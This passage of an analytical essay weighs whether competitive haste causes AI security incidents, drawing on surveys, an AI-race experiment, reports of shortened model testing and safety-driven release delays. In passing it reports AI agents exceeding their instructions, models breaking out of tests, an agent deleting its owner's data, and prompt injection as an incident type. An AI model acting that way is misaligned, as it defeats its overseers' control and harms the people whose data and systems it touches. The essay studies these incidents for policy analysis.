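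The finding that 92% lacked proper access controls needs a comparison group. Perrow makes this point about accident investigators, who blame conditions at the accident site without checking whether sites without accidents had them too. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Of all 602 organisations, 40% used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If both questions measured the same thing, about 52% of the organisations without an AI incident would have lacked controls.

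A gap between 92% and 52% would be large, but a company that has just had an AI incident may be quicker to judge that its controls were not "proper". Companies with and without AI incidents may also differ in how much they use AI. The study does not include companies with no breach at all, which would be the most useful comparison.

IBM's press release refers to a breach "targeting" AI models or applications, while Emerging Europe describes incidents "involving" them. An agent that deleted its owner's data would fit the second description better than the first. IBM's list of incident types includes prompt injection, but the two most common types, at 27% each, were compromised connections or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. This supports the view that many AI incidents come from ordinary security weaknesses.

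IBM sells products that address the problems its study finds. According to Emerging Europe, the researchers chose the sample by judgement, leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, and did not test whether the companies that declined to take part were different. Respondents were also describing their own employers' failures. The figures can't give a reliable incident rate for companies in general, though none of this makes them wrong.

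Other industry surveys use even broader terms. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for agents. According to the briefing, 80% of organisations reported "risky agent behaviors", which include unauthorised access and improper exposure of data. The briefing also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY, in which 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to "AI failures". That term could include failed projects or bad forecasts that involved no security problem.

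Academic surveys are more independent of security vendors, but they have asked different people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. One expert predicted that competition would push companies to release models even when they expected serious harm, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. According to another comment in the study, developers will also have an opposing incentive to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island. These informed opinions about incentives don't measure how many companies skipped a review.

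### Competition in an experiment

Experiments can test whether people take more risks in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

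Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

A later, exploratory analysis found that players copied their rivals. In one version of the statistical model, an opponent's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less stable, and its statistical significance depended on whether the model included each player's first choice.

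This is modest evidence that one company's haste can encourage another's. It doesn't show that competition itself caused the unsafe choices, because every participant was in a race. The players also bore all the risk they created, whereas the companies Anderson describes pass most of it to others. The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% therefore gives some reason to doubt that making companies bear more of the loss will always slow them down.

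### Testing time and known flaws

The most direct evidence of haste is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time testers get before a release. The report had eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now got days, sometimes less than a week. Several outlets carried the story, but it is a single report based on unnamed sources.

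The lost time could matter because testers of GPT-4 found concerning capabilities only after two months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*. A few days of testing at the same pace would have missed them. Better automated tests may have made up for some of the lost time. OpenAI also says it has given outside evaluators access to early versions of models, so testing can begin before the final version is ready.

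The pressure seems to have continued and to affect more than one company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers had days instead of the weeks they had before, and often shared one usage-capped connection. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Anderson described a similar problem in older security certification, where vendors paid for their own evaluations and could look for the most lenient evaluator.

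Shorter tests make a company more likely to miss a flaw, but no published figures link testing time to later incidents. Longer testing before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. For such models, how soon a company first runs them matters more than how soon it releases them.

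When a company ships a product with a known flaw, it matters whether waiting would have removed the flaw. Replit could have used a known method to separate its customers' development and live databases before releasing its agent. By contrast, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a vendor that waited for a complete fix might never release an agent that reads email. The vendor can still decide how much the agent may do at release.

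LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule is a rare trace of the pressure to release quickly, although the October attacker could have succeeded without it.

### Releases delayed for safety

Several companies delayed models for safety reasons in 2026, so competition does not always win. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent and OpenAI wanted to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the release as cancelled rather than delayed.

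On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay at an earlier stage of building a model. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

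Some coverage confused this with a delayed release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the company was pausing the release of its latest model. The paused releases Amodei mentioned were earlier decisions. Anthropic had held back new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly".

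The delays show that a leading company can wait when it wants to. They are weaker evidence against the economic account, because an incident would probably have hurt these companies more than it would have before. OpenAI announced its delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken out of tests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies that share the danger of a disaster. The companies keep racing when the danger is low and stop when it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

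Waiting may also cost a company less than the simple example assumes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. Investors may have thought the delay reduced the risk of an expensive failure, though one day's share price can move for many reasons.

Companies' policies still allow competition to determine whether they slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for withdrawing its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. The policy's reasoning is that if one developer paused while others continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was keeping a powerful model internal without slowing its development overall.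 Delaying the release protects customers from that model but doesn't prevent incidents inside the company.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company might reasonably want both if it would delay only when its rivals had to delay too. Nobody has yet shown that any of these delays reduced incidents.

### Fast repair and access for defenders

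Fast release also has safety benefits. Users find problems that laboratory testing would miss, and a company that runs its product on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once. Releasing small changes frequently may also make it easier to identify which one caused a failure.

Whether this outweighs the extra exposure depends on how many people use the product before the repair. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 100,000 each week. Releasing the product to a million users and repairing it after two weeks would harm about 20 people. A trial with 10,000 users would harm about one, even if the repair took eight weeks. A limited trial can therefore reveal much of what a full release would, with less harm, although it may miss flaws that rarely appear.

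Repairs can also be slow. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Anderson explains why repairing flaws one by one can leave an attacker with plenty to use. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from the other figures.) The defender does much better if one change removes a whole class of bugs, as Replit's did when it separated its databases.

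Restricting access to a powerful model can help attackers if they get a similar one elsewhere while defenders go without. Defenders use models to look for flaws, as Wiz did when it searched LiteLLM's code with Claude Code. IBM's study found that organisations using AI extensively in security had average breach costs of about $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those using none. But better-run security teams may both adopt AI and contain breaches faster, so the difference in costs doesn't measure the benefit of access.

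This argument supports giving trusted defenders early access to a model. A company can do that without releasing an agent with permission to change live databases before anyone has tested it on a copy, so the argument doesn't justify such a release.

### Does speed cause incidents?

Speed is plausibly an independent cause of some incidents. If a company knew how to remove a flaw, needed only a few more weeks, and released the product anyway to beat a rival, waiting would have prevented the harm. Replit's shared database may be such a case, but the public record doesn't show whether the company considered separating the databases and put it off.

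More often, speed seems to worsen the effects of other causes. It puts agents with broad permissions into more companies, leaves less time to find their mistakes, and lets a flaw reach more users before it is fixed. Slowing down without fixing anything would only postpone that harm. For example, LiteLLM had five months to revoke its key, and the delay benefited only the attacker.

There is too little evidence to say how large this multiplier is. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that there are not yet any large, long-term comparisons of incident rates under different kinds of security framework. A study of deployment speed would need to compare similar products that received different amounts of testing. It would also need to account for the number of tasks each product performed, because a product released earlier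 has more time to accumulate incidents.

Changes in liability could test the economic account, as they did for cash machines. If a law made some vendors pay for the damage their agents cause, Anderson's argument predicts that those vendors would test for longer, grant their agents narrower permissions, and have fewer incidents per task than similar vendors the law didn't cover. A rule requiring tests before release would provide more direct evidence about the effect of rapid deployment. If companies tested for longer and fixed the problems they found, but incidents per task stayed the same, haste would seem to be a minor cause and Perrow's explanation would deserve more weight.
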